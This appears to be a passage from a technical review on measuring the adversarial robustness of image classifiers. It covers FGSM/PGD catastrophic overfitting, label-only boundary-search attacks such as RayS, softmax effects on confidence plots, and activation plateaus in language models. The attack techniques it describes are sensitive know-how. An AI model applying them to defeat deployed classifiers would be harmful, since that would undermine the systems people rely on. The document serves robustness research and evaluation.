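| Size of change | FGSM-trained, under FGSM | FGSM-trained, under PGD | PGD-trained, under FGSM | PGD-trained, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17% | 0.19% | 70.87% | 70.50% |
| 5/255 | 91.33% | 0.04% | 64.14% | 63.10% |
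| 9/255 | 58.07% | 0.04% | 50.86% | 45.94% |
| 13/255 | 49.33% | 0.07% | 40.66% | 30.32% |
| 17/255 | 41.18% | 0.04% | 31.47% | 16.96% |

The FGSM-trained network misclassified 61.83% of images at 3/255 but only 8.67% at 5/255, so at least 53% of the images went from misclassified to correctly classified between those two distances. An evaluation that used FGSM only at 5/255 would have counted all of them as robust.

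The paper calls this epsilon overfitting, because the network does well at particular step sizes and badly at others. Training with a larger step moved the peak in accuracy further out, which suggests that the network had adapted to the distance used in training. The bump in the loss close to the image, which flattens further out, appeared on all three datasets the paper plotted. Ordinary training also distorted the loss there, but in no consistent pattern.

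*SORA* uses two slopes to estimate where on the line the loss peaks. If s₀ is the slope of the loss at the start of a step of length α and s₁ is its slope at the end, and the curve between them is a parabola, the peak is at

α* = α / (1 − s₁/s₀)

If the step is 8/255 and the loss falls at the end as fast as it rose at the start, the slope ratio s₁/s₀ is −1 and the peak is at 4/255. If the loss rises at least as fast at the end as at the start, the parabola has no peak ahead and the method takes the longest step allowed. Training already computes both gradients, so the estimate adds almost no computation. In practice, the method replaces α in the numerator with a constant, averages the slope ratio over earlier batches, and gives each pixel value a random share of the resulting step.

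On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, removing the adaptive step size lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%. Removing the random shares barely changed accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the method used the longest step for almost all of training, so the estimate rarely made a difference.

Catastrophic overfitting is not limited to FGSM, since Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, observed it when they trained with a single step of DeepFool. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports an early sign of it. While the network still seems to be training normally, the attack step lowers the loss on a few training examples. Comparing the loss at the two ends of the step is enough to find them.

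Researchers still disagree about what triggers the collapse. Kim and colleagues attribute it to the fixed step length, while *SORA* also points to the lack of variety in the step's direction. *A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting* describes the fundamental cause as poorly understood and attributes the collapse to rapid growth in the mixed Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives.

### Searching for the nearest crossing

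Every crossing distance is an upper limit on the radius, so it makes sense to look for the direction with the smallest one. This is especially useful to an attacker who sees only the predicted label. Without scores, the attacker has no gradient, and small changes to the image usually leave the label unchanged. But the attacker can still measure t*(d) by moving in direction d until the label changes.

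Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, used this measurement as the quantity to minimise. The label changes abruptly, but the crossing distance usually changes smoothly as the direction turns, so an attacker can estimate which way to turn. The attack begins with a direction towards an image of another class. It takes evenly spaced steps along that line until the label changes, and then locates the crossing by binary search. Next, it turns the direction slightly by adding βu, where u is random and β is small, and measures the distance again. The estimate

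[(t*(d + βu) − t*(d)) / β]·u

points towards directions with longer crossing distances, so the attack averages 20 such estimates and turns the opposite way.

On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 distance to the adversarial examples found fell from 0.205 after about 41,000 queries to the model to 0.145 after about 134,000. An attack with full access to the network found adversarial examples at 0.101. All three figures are upper limits on the average distance to the boundary, so reporting the first as the actual distance would have made the network look at least twice as robust as it was.

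Later attacks needed fewer queries. *Sign-OPT* (2019) uses a single query to test whether a small turn shortens the distance, by checking if the model is still wrong at the old distance in the new direction. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) does not estimate gradients. It searches only directions in which every pixel value goes up or down by the same amount, as in FGSM. It starts with all the signs positive, flips them in progressively smaller blocks and keeps any flip that brings the crossing closer. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) makes this kind of search faster.

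The measured distance can vary several-fold depending on the search method. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the average ℓ∞ distance was 0.202 with *Sign-OPT*, 0.060 with HopSkipJump, another label-only attack, and 0.038 with RayS. *Sign-OPT* was at a disadvantage because it was designed for the ℓ2 norm. Even the smallest average was above the test's budget of 0.031, yet RayS reduced the network's accuracy to 54.0% within that budget, because an average can hide many images that lie much closer to the boundary.

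Chen and Gu also compared RayS with 100-step PGD on five training methods, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and the same budget.

| Training method | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under RayS | Average distance found by RayS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 50.6% | 54.0% | 0.038 |
| TRADES | 56.3% | 57.3% | 0.040 |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.1% | 42.5% | 0.029 |
| Feature scattering | 70.4% | 44.5% | 0.030 |
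| Adversarial interpolation | 75.3% | 46.9% | 0.031 |

The last three methods ranked above the first two under PGD but below them under RayS. RayS needs no gradient or loss function, so it could find nearby errors that PGD had missed. On the first two networks, PGD found only slightly more errors than RayS, even though RayS used only labels.

RayS can also miss errors because it assumes that each line crosses the boundary only once. Before it measures a new direction, it tests the point at the shortest distance found so far and discards the direction if the model is correct there. Suppose the shortest distance so far is 0.5 and the new line has the three crossings described above, at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. The model is correct at 0.5, so RayS discards the direction even though it reaches an error at 0.2. The check saves many queries on networks where each line crosses the boundary once, but it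 could overstate the radius of a network with catastrophic overfitting, where errors often lie close to the image with correct predictions beyond them.

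## Are sudden flips in confidence a property of the model or of the plot?

On a confidence plot, confidence in the correct class often stays near 100% for most of the line and then drops to almost 0% within one or two grid points. This flip reflects a sharp change in the model if the logits change steeply there, but softmax can also turn a steady change in the logits into a sudden flip. A coarse grid can make any change look instantaneous, because the plot just joins the two points on either side of it.

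### How softmax sharpens a steady change

Take a two-class network whose margin along a slice is g(t) = 5 − 10t. Its confidence in the correct class is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g(t)))

Confidence is 0.99 when the margin is ln 99, or about 4.6, and 0.01 when the margin is −4.6. The margin falls by 10 per unit of distance, so confidence drops from 0.99 to 0.01 over a distance of 0.92. The curve slopes down across almost the whole range from t = 0 to t = 1 and passes 50% at t = 0.5.

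Multiplying both logits by ten changes the margin to 50 − 100t. Confidence then falls from 0.99 to 0.01 over a distance of only 0.092, so the plot shows a sudden drop instead of a gradual one, but the crossing is still at t = 0.5. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number never changes which is largest, so the network makes the same prediction for every image and its robust radius is unchanged.

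A margin that really does drop suddenly can produce nearly the same plot. Suppose another network's margin stays at 5 until t = 0.45, falls linearly to −5 at t = 0.55 and then stays there. Between those two points its margin is also 50 − 100t, so its confidence matches the rescaled network's. Everywhere else, the two confidences differ by less than 0.007. A reader could not tell the curves apart, although the rescaled network's margin falls steadily along the whole line and the other network's margin is flat for nine tenths of it.

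With a sample every 0.2, both curves drop from above 0.99 at t = 0.4 to below 0.01 at t = 0.6. A finer grid would show the values between those points, but it would not show which of the two networks has the cliff.

Curves for all the classes therefore show which class scores highest at each sampled point and roughly where along the line the top class changes. They do not show how close the boundary is in other directions, and the width of a flip does not show whether the underlying score fell steeply or steadily.

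If the confidences were saved with enough digits, a researcher can recover the difference between any two logits, because the denominators in the softmax formula cancel:

z_a − z_b = ln p_a − ln p_b

This fails once a confidence has been rounded to exactly 1 or 0, as can happen in floating-point arithmetic. The recovered slope also depends on how the network is scaled, since it was 10 for the first network and 100 for its rescaled copy. Dividing each margin by its starting value removes this dependence. Both networks then give the line 1 − 2t, while the network with the cliff gives a flat line with a sudden drop. The division is unreliable for images whose starting margin is close to zero.

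Even a margin plot can bend sharply when every logit is a straight line, because the strongest rival may change. If the correct class leads one rival by 5 − 2t and another by 8 − 10t, the margin is 5 − 2t until t = 0.375 and then 8 − 10t, which falls five times as fast. Plotting the lead over each rival separately gives two straight lines.

### Temperature scaling and label smoothing

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T before softmax, usually to make a trained network's confidence match how often it is right. Setting T = 10 would undo the tenfold rescaling above and restore the gentle curve. The decision boundary is the same for any positive T.

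With more than two classes, temperature also changes the height at which the curves cross, though not where they cross along the line. Suppose the logits at a crossing are 2, 2 and 0. The two leading classes each have a confidence of 0.47 at T = 1, 0.35 at T = 10 and almost exactly 0.50 at T = 0.1.

Ordinary training sets a target confidence of 1 for the correct class, so the loss keeps falling as the correct logit's lead over the others grows. Label smoothing lowers that target. With ten classes, a common form uses targets of 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit leads each of the others by ln 91, or about 4.5, and a larger lead raises it. A slice through a network trained this way tends to start at a lower confidence and fall more gradually.

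Training with label smoothing gives a network different weights, which may move the decision boundary closer to an input or further away, so its robustness has to be measured again. Shrinking all the logits by the same factor would leave the boundary in place. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues, 2021) reports that one earlier study found that label smoothing improved robustness, while several others found that it hid useful gradients and protected against only a few attacks.

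Adversarial training also changes the logits and the boundary. Seguin and colleagues compared two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 by the gap between their largest and second-largest logits. The adversarially trained network had much smaller gaps, few of them above five, yet it kept 41.5% accuracy under two of AutoAttack's attacks, while the ordinary network kept none. Within the adversarially trained network, images with larger gaps were more likely to stay correctly classified under attack. A slice's starting height can therefore help rank images by robustness within one network, but it can be misleading when comparing two networks.

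### Why the loss hides the boundary

Yu and colleagues use a ten-class example to explain the blank areas in cross-entropy plots. All nine wrong classes have a logit of 1, while the correct class's logit rises from 0 to 9. The table gives the confidence and loss at several margins.

| Margin | Confidence in the correct class | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.04 | 3.24 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
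| 1 | 0.23 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.997 | 0.003 |

The loss falls by 1.93 as the margin rises from 0 to 3, but by less than 0.06 as it rises from 5 to 8. An attack could therefore reduce an image's margin from 8 to 5, a loss of more than a third, without visibly changing a plot whose loss axis runs up to 3 or more.

The example also shows why no single loss value marks the boundary. Here the loss at the boundary is 2.30, because all ten classes are tied. If only two classes were tied and the rest had much lower logits, the loss there would be about 0.69. In the table, a loss of 1.46 corresponds to a correct prediction, but if only one rival class had a non-negligible probability, the same loss would correspond to a margin of about −1.2 and a wrong prediction.

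Yu and colleagues therefore plot the margin. In their side-by-side plots, the margin surface resembles the loss surface where the loss varies. It also shows the shape of the areas that are blank in the loss plot.

The choice between loss and margin also matters in training. Yu and colleagues trained one MNIST network with a penalty on the gradient of the loss and another with a penalty on the gradient of the margin. Under a ten-step attack with a budget of 0.1, the two networks' accuracies were almost equal, at 87.9% and 88.1%. At a budget of 0.2, they fell to 19.9% and 64.9%. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to softmax and cross-entropy, which can make the loss gradient small before any penalty applies. A ten-step attack is weak by current standards, so the absolute accuracies may be too high.

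### A large margin does not rule out rapid change

The margin at the original image gives no limit on how fast the scores change around it. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, prove this using the local Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate of change in the logits between any two points within a distance r of the image x:

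L_x(r) = sup ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ / ‖x₁ − x₂‖

Their theorem says that, however large a margin, small a loss and high a rate of change one asks for, some classifier has all three at the same point. The proof constructs one with two classes. The logit of the wrong class is always zero, and the logit of the correct class at a point z is

A − n⟨z − x, u⟩

where u is a direction of unit length and the angle brackets measure how far z has moved along it. The margin on the slice in direction u is A − nt. A large A gives a large margin and a small loss at the image, and a large n makes the logits change as fast as one likes.

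The classifier in the proof has no "hidden cliff", the paper's term for the danger, because its logits change at the same rate everywhere. With A = 5 and n = 10, it gives the slice 5 − 10t from the start of this section. A margin that starts at A reaches zero at distance A/n in this direction, so for any given A, a large enough n brings the boundary arbitrarily close to the image. A high rate of change alone doesn't put the boundary nearby, since a margin of one million that falls by one million per unit of distance reaches zero at t = 1.

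The theorem shows that such classifiers exist, but not that training produces them. Experiments by Asante and colleagues are more informative about trained networks. To save time, they ran PGD on only 20% of the images in each training batch and compared ways of choosing those images. On CIFAR-10, choosing by margin gave 31.92% robust accuracy, no better than the 31.95% from choosing at random. They also tried flipping, cropping or otherwise altering the images and choosing those whose logits changed most relative to the size of the change in the image. This gave 38.49% robust accuracy.

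This suggests that the model's behaviour around an image contains useful information that the image's margin lacks. But a flipped or cropped image usually lies far outside a budget of 8/255, so the score is at best an indirect measure of the model's behaviour within that budget. The evaluation also used only a 50-step PGD attack, so the gain might be smaller under stronger attacks.

### Flat stretches and rapid changes in language models

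Some of the clearest evidence of real abrupt transitions comes from language models, where researchers have measured the output before the final softmax. A language model reads text as tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next one. For each token, it passes a list of numbers, called an activation, through a series of layers. Each layer adds its output to these numbers, and researchers call the running total the residual stream.

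Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts that differed only in their last word. One prompt ended "the street was very" and its partner "the street was in". They recorded the last token's activation after the first layer, A for one prompt and B for the other. They then ran the first prompt again with A replaced by

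A + α(B − A)

at 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the output of the last layer moved. In a small model called Qwen2-0.5B, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, and then hardly changed again. For prompts with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was close to a straight line.

The final softmax can't have caused the jump, because the measurement comes before it. The network's design doesn't fully explain the jump either, since models with random weights gave nearly straight curves that became sharper with training. The jump also doesn't correspond to a single unit switching on or off, because hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer changed sign between the two prompts, while the output usually jumped only once. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma.

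Transformers, the standard design for language models, also use softmax in their attention blocks, which combine information from different tokens. This softmax could in principle create a plateau. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, tested this in GPT-2 Large by holding each attention block's output constant while they moved between two activations. The curve barely changed, but the plateaus disappeared when they held constant the output of the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately.

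They also found that the transition sharpens gradually from layer to layer. A simple calculation shows how a series of mild steps can produce an abrupt change. Suppose each layer maps a position s between 0 and 1 to 3s² − 2s³, an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle, where its slope is 1.5. After ten layers, the slope in the middle is 1.5^10, or about 58.

Shinkle and Heimersheim also used derivatives to calculate how sensitive the MLPs were at each point along the path. The sensitivity rose sharply where the output jumped. Since derivatives don't depend on the spacing of the points, coarse sampling is unlikely to explain the jumps. However, their published curves are examples from one model, and some pairs of prompts gave no plateau.

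The best control compares real activations with artificial ones. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, moved activations along circles instead of straight lines to keep their length constant, and measured how fast the output of several layers changed with the angle. Between two real activations, the output changed slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. This barrier was absent between artificial activations with similar statistics. In tests on 128 new pairs of real activations, the height of the barrier distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996 across the models. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen real pair has a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial one, so 0.5 would be chance. The network and the measurement were the same for both kinds of pair, so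 the barriers reflect what the models learned.

Finlayson and colleagues also found that real and artificial examples differed in speed only along the path between two of them, not at the activation itself. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) had already reported in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* that artificial activations, built in a different way, lacked the plateaus found around real ones.

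### A steady score behind a sudden change in behaviour

In language models, too, softmax can turn a steady change in scores into a sudden change in probability. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a multiple of a fixed direction to its activations. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) steered models towards personas such as a narcissist while giving them up to 128 examples of the persona's answers. They then measured the probability of an answer that matched the persona.

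Bigelow and colleagues propose that steering and examples make separate contributions to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which for two possible answers is the difference between their logits. Each contribution changes steadily, but the probability stays low, rises rapidly around 50% and then levels off. A small increase in steering can therefore change the model's behaviour abruptly without a jump in the log-odds. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probabilities predicted by this account had an average correlation of 0.98 with probabilities they held back from fitting.

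This is good evidence that the proposal predicts behaviour, but weaker evidence that the log-odds change steadily throughout. Near 0% and 100%, large errors in the log-odds barely affect the probability, so a correlation between probabilities would barely change because of them. The result doesn't conflict with the plateaus that Janiak and colleagues found, because in their examples the difference between two logits also stayed flat and then jumped.

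### Most of these directions are not adversarial

In most of these experiments, the direction points towards another prompt's activation, towards a concept or in a random direction. A long plateau on the way to another prompt therefore doesn't rule out an early failure in a direction that an attacker would choose. The researchers also changed activations inside the network, which someone who can only type text cannot do directly.

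How far a plateau extends depends on the direction. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations in an early layer and recorded the angle at which the output changed by more than a set amount. Some directions represented concepts, such as the average difference between sentences about "he" and "she". The researchers compared pairs of these directions with mixtures of the two and summarised the results with an exponent p. If p = 2, a mixture ends the plateau at the same angle as either direction alone, after adjusting for differences in their individual strength. A higher p means the mixture needs a larger angle.

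The average exponent was 2.42 for concept directions and 2.03 for random ones. If two concept directions are equally strong, an exponent of 2.42 means that the sine of the angle has to be about 6% larger for an even mixture than for either direction alone. The effect is small, but exponents above 2 appeared in all six models tested, including Gemma-2-9B. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the effect as a sign that models suppress small errors while still responding to meaningful features. They acknowledge that plateaus could instead reflect a general robustness learned in training, or a tendency to move unusual activations back towards the normal range.

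Of the tested directions, those from a method called MELBO are most like an attack, because it searches for the direction that changes a later layer most, although it doesn't aim for a wrong answer. By one measure of change in the model's predictions, the most responsive direction had up to about 70 times the effect of the least responsive one, so a plateau in one direction doesn't reliably show how soon the output will change in another.

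## Does a smooth or flat slice mean a more robust model?

Adversarially trained networks tend to have smoother loss surfaces than ordinary ones, and papers on new defences often present a smooth or flat surface as evidence of robustness. This reasoning is plausible because if the loss is low at an image and rises slowly in every direction, an attacker has to move a long way to change the prediction. But a slice shows the loss along only one direction.

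### How slope and curvature limit the distance

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, turned this reasoning into a formula for a two-class model. With two classes, the prediction changes when the cross-entropy loss reaches ln 2, or about 0.69. Let Δ be the gap between that threshold and the loss at the original image, and let s be the ℓ2 length of the gradient there. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, and let ν be its largest eigenvalue, which is the greatest curvature in any direction. If the loss is close to quadratic near the image, a change δ raises it by

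∇L·δ + ½·δᵀHδ

For a change of length r, the first term is at most s·r and the second at most ½·ν·r². The loss therefore can't reach the threshold until

s·r + ½·ν·r² ≥ Δ

Solving for r gives a lower bound on the distance:

r ≥ (s/ν)·(√(1 + 2νΔ/s²) − 1)

With Δ = s = 1, the bound is 0.73 for a curvature of 1, 0.5 for a curvature of 4 and 0.33 for a curvature of 12. As the curvature approaches zero, the bound approaches Δ/s, which is 1. For a given loss and gradient, the threshold is further away when the curvature is lower.

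Moving along the direction u where the loss curves most gives an upper bound of the same form, with s replaced by the slope along u. The two bounds are equal when the gradient lies along u. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the average cosine between the gradient and u, ignoring sign, was 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after fine-tuning on adversarial examples, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. This alignment is the best argument for judging robustness from a slice along the gradient, since that slice often includes much of the strongest curvature. But the slice shows only the slope and curvature along its own line, while the lower bound depends on the largest values over all directions.

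Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that their result seems to contradict Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear. Under the formula, the two explanations seem compatible. A perfectly linear loss still reaches the threshold at Δ/s, which is close to the image if the slope is steep, as in the linear argument. The new result concerns curvature that makes the slope steeper further out.

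### Training for low curvature

Adversarial training lowers curvature, but low curvature could be a side effect of robustness instead of a cause. To find out, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks for low curvature directly, without adversarial examples. Their method, CURE, adds the penalty

‖∇L(x + hv) − ∇L(x)‖²

where v is a unit vector along the sign of the gradient and h is a short distance. The penalty is small if the gradient barely changes over that step. They fine-tuned ordinary CIFAR-10 networks this way for 20 epochs and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255.

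| Training method | Unaltered images, ResNet-18 | Unaltered images, WideResNet-28-10 | PGD, ResNet-18 | PGD, WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 94.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CURE | 81.2% | 83.1% | 36.3% | 41.4% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 87.3% | 43.7% | 45.8% |

Masked gradients probably don't explain the improvement. On the larger network, 100 steps of PGD lowered accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that uses no gradients left it at 44.5%. The experiment is good evidence that flattening the loss can make a network more robust, but it doesn't isolate the effect of curvature. In a two-class model whose margin falls at a steady rate k, the curvature of the loss is k²·p(1 − p), where p is the confidence in the correct class. A penalty on curvature can therefore also make the margin fall more slowly.

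CURE remained 4.4 to 7.4 percentage points less robust than adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest either that adversarial training has effects a second-order analysis misses, or that they didn't find the best settings for CURE.

### Training for local linearity

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured smoothness over the whole perturbation budget instead of through second derivatives at the image. Their measure is the largest error that a straight-line prediction of the loss makes anywhere within the budget:

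γ = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x)|

The change in the loss is the straight-line prediction plus this error, so for every allowed δ,

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |δ·∇L(x)| + γ

This bound doesn't assume that the loss is quadratic, but it requires γ, the maximum error over all directions. The error along one slice is only a lower limit on γ, just as a crossing distance is only an upper limit on the robust radius. Qin and colleagues had to estimate γ with a search of 50 gradient steps.

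In one experiment, CIFAR-10 networks were trained adversarially with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps of PGD. With one or two steps, γ was around 10 and the networks had 0% accuracy under a strong attack. With four or more, γ was around 0.1 and accuracy was about 46%. The loss surface for one test image was jagged after training with one or two steps and smooth after eight. In this experiment, smoothness distinguished the networks that had failed completely from the others.

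Qin and colleagues then added γ and a penalty on the straight-line change itself to the training loss, a method they call local linearity regularisation (LLR). Even a network trained with only the γ term and two search steps per image kept 44.50% accuracy under the strong attack, compared with 0% for two-step adversarial training. The next table compares full LLR with other methods on WideResNet-40-8 networks, all with smooth units in place of ReLUs. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's predictions on original and attacked images. The stronger attack targets every wrong class in turn.

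| Training method | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| TRADES | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| CURE | 47.69% | 45.51% |
| LLR | 54.95% | 52.81% |

LLR lost about two points when the attack became stronger, while adversarial training lost more than five and fell from first place to third. This fits the idea that a nearly linear loss is easy to attack, so a weak attack already finds most of the errors.

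On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, LLR had 47.0% robust accuracy and adversarial training had 39.7%. LLR took 7 hours to train, compared with 36 for adversarial training on the same hardware. Qin and colleagues tested only the first 1,000 images and did not run the stronger attack there, because it would have had to try 1,000 labels. At 16/255, compared with adversarial training, LLR had slightly lower robust accuracy, at 6.1%, and much lower accuracy on unaltered images.

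Both papers predate AutoAttack, so their figures are not directly comparable with current scores. In 2020, *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* described curvature and local linearity regularisation as fast methods that only matched the robustness of adversarial training.

Later work used the same ideas for narrower purposes. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls as training continues. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) used the straight-line error to prevent catastrophic overfitting. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calculates an upper limit on a network's curvature from limits on its layers, and uses it to certify a distance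 within which the prediction cannot change. This limit holds in every direction, so it avoids the main weakness of a slice, which shows only one.

### Flat curves around vulnerable images

A loss curve can be flat even when the decision boundary is close. Gradient masking is one cause, and saturated logits can have a similar effect in a model with no defence.

Suppose one network's margin along a line is 1 − 2t, and a second network has the same logits multiplied by ten, so its margin is 10 − 20t. Both cross the boundary at t = 0.5. The table gives the slope and curvature of each network's loss at the original image, and the distance that the second-order formula predicts from them.

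| Margin | Slope of the loss | Curvature of the loss | Predicted distance | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 2t | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 10 − 20t | 0.0009 | 0.018 | 8.7 | 0.50 |

The prediction for the second network is about 17 times too large. The network's confidence is almost 1, so its loss is almost flat at the image, and a quadratic curve fitted there does not capture the steep increase that follows.

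Which network looks flatter also depends on the range of the plot. Between t = 0 and t = 0.2, the first network's loss rises by 0.12 and the second's by 0.002. Between t = 0 and t = 1, the first network's loss rises by 1 and the second's by 10. A researcher who judged robustness by flatness would consider the second network more robust on the short plot and the first more robust on the long one, although the two are equally robust.

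The third cause is a harmless direction. Consider a model with two inputs, a and b, both zero at the start, and the margin

g(a, b) = 1 − 0.1a − 400b²

The gradient at the start lies along a, so a researcher drawing a slice in the gradient direction would plot the margin along a. That margin falls in a straight line from 1 at a = 0 to 0.99 at a = 0.1, and it doesn't reach zero until a = 10. Along b, the margin reaches zero at b = 0.05. Because the function is smooth everywhere, the slice along a shows no sign of this nearby boundary.

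A PGD attack that started exactly at the original input would never leave the a axis, because the slope in the b direction is zero everywhere on that axis. A random start would almost always avoid this, since even at b = 0.001 the slope along b is eight times the slope along a.

The second-order bound also reveals the danger, because it uses the largest curvature in any direction. With −g as the loss, the gradient has length 0.1 and the largest curvature is 800, so the lower bound is 0.0499. This example is unfavourable to slices because its strongest curvature is at right angles to the gradient. In the networks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured, the two directions were often close.

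Adding a second, random axis to the plot would help little if the model had 3,072 inputs, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has values. On average, only 1/3,072 of a random direction's squared length would lie along any one input dimension. Over a distance of 0.1, the curved term would then lower the margin by about 0.001, which is too little to see on the plot.

### A smooth surface in two random directions

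The same problem affects the evidence for the defence in *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025). This defence places a small trainable filter in front of a fixed ImageNet classifier, choosing the filter at random from a set of four each time the classifier runs. Training makes the filters' gradients point in different directions, so it is harder for an attacker to find one change that works against all of them.

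To check for gradient masking, they plotted the loss on a 41 × 41 grid along two random perpendicular directions of unit length, from −3/255 to 3/255. The surface was smooth and nearly flat, with a total variation of about 4 to 5 × 10⁻⁵. They take this as evidence that the defence doesn't rely on masking.

The plot covers a tiny area, extending an ℓ2 distance of only 3/255 from its centre to its edge. A 224 × 224 colour image contains 150,528 numbers, so a move of that length changes a typical number by less than a hundredth of a brightness step. The attacks in the main tests could change every number by four steps, which is an ℓ2 distance of 6.1, about 500 times as far.

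Random directions would also produce roughly this little variation. Guesmi and Shafique report a median gradient length of 1.67 for one of their defended networks. Along a random direction, the typical slope would be 1.67/√150,528, or about 0.004, and the loss would change by about 10⁻⁴ across the whole plot. Along the gradient, it would change by about 0.04 over the same distance. The plot is therefore so flat mainly because its directions are nearly perpendicular to the gradient.

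A second check has a similar weakness. Guesmi and Shafique compared the slope predicted by the gradient with the slope measured by moving the image slightly in ten random directions. The median difference was between 0.005 and 0.008, which they consider small, but the slopes should typically be about 0.004. A gradient of zero would have produced differences about as large, so this check can't show that the gradients are accurate.

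Plots along random directions can still reveal a problem. Mosbach and colleagues found distorted loss surfaces along two random directions, and stronger attacks then defeated two of the three defences. A jagged surface along random directions is a reason to try a stronger attack, but a smooth one is only weak evidence that the surface is smooth in the directions an attacker would choose. The loss in the DRIFT plot has a steady slope, which is evidence against a complete plateau at this image.

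Each point on the surface is a mean over the same 128 random choices of filter. This removes noise from the plot, but the adaptive attacks in the main tests averaged only five choices per step. When Guesmi and Shafique increased that number for PGD, robust accuracy on a vision transformer fell considerably.

| Budget | 5 random choices | 10 random choices | 20 random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.96% | 77.20% | 76.14% |
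| 2/255 | 74.55% | 64.50% | 60.79% |
| 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% |
| 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% |

At 4/255, going from 10 choices to 20 still lowered accuracy by almost six points, so an attack with more choices might lower it further. This table is more informative about the defence than the loss surface is, because it shows that noisy gradients were weakening the five-choice attack even though the averaged surface was smooth.

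### Ranking training methods by eye

Other papers use flatness to compare training methods. *AdaGAT* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) trains a large target network alongside a smaller guide network. The target learns to match its logits on attacked images to the guide's logits on unaltered ones. AdaGAT adds a second loss term that adjusts only the guide, to keep it close to the target.

Liu and colleagues plotted loss surfaces for the baseline method and for AdaGAT, with a 20-step PGD direction on one axis and a random direction on the other. They describe AdaGAT's surfaces as visibly flatter and take this as a sign of greater robustness, but report no numerical measure of flatness. AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 gives the same ranking, with 52.23% for the baseline and 53.59% and 53.87% for the two versions of AdaGAT. However, these differences are under two points, and a comparison of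 one baseline with two versions of one method is weak evidence that flatness can rank training methods in general.

In Liu and colleagues' accuracy table, GAIRAT, which gives more weight to training images near the boundary, ranked first of eight methods under 20-step PGD, with 59.54%, but last under AutoAttack, with 40.30%. They did not plot GAIRAT's surface. One axis of their plots comes from 20-step PGD, so a plot of it could miss the same errors that this attack missed. Plotting it would have been a better test of whether visible flatness predicts robustness.

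Differences in logit scale could also affect the comparison, a problem that plotting the margin divided by its starting value would avoid.

### Similar loss curves at a small budget

Durgule tested how well the shape of an attack's path reflects robustness. He trained a network with two convolutional layers on Fashion-MNIST in three ways and measured robust accuracy under 20-step PGD with three random restarts.

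| Training method | Unaltered images | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule then took 3,000 images that each network classified correctly and recorded the loss, the gradient and the prediction at every step of a single 20-step attack. The average loss rose quickly for the ordinary network and slowly for the two adversarially trained ones. At the last step, the averages for those two differed by only 0.052 (0.388 and 0.440), but the two networks' robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 differed by nearly 60 points. He concludes that a smooth, slowly rising loss doesn't reliably indicate how robust a network is.

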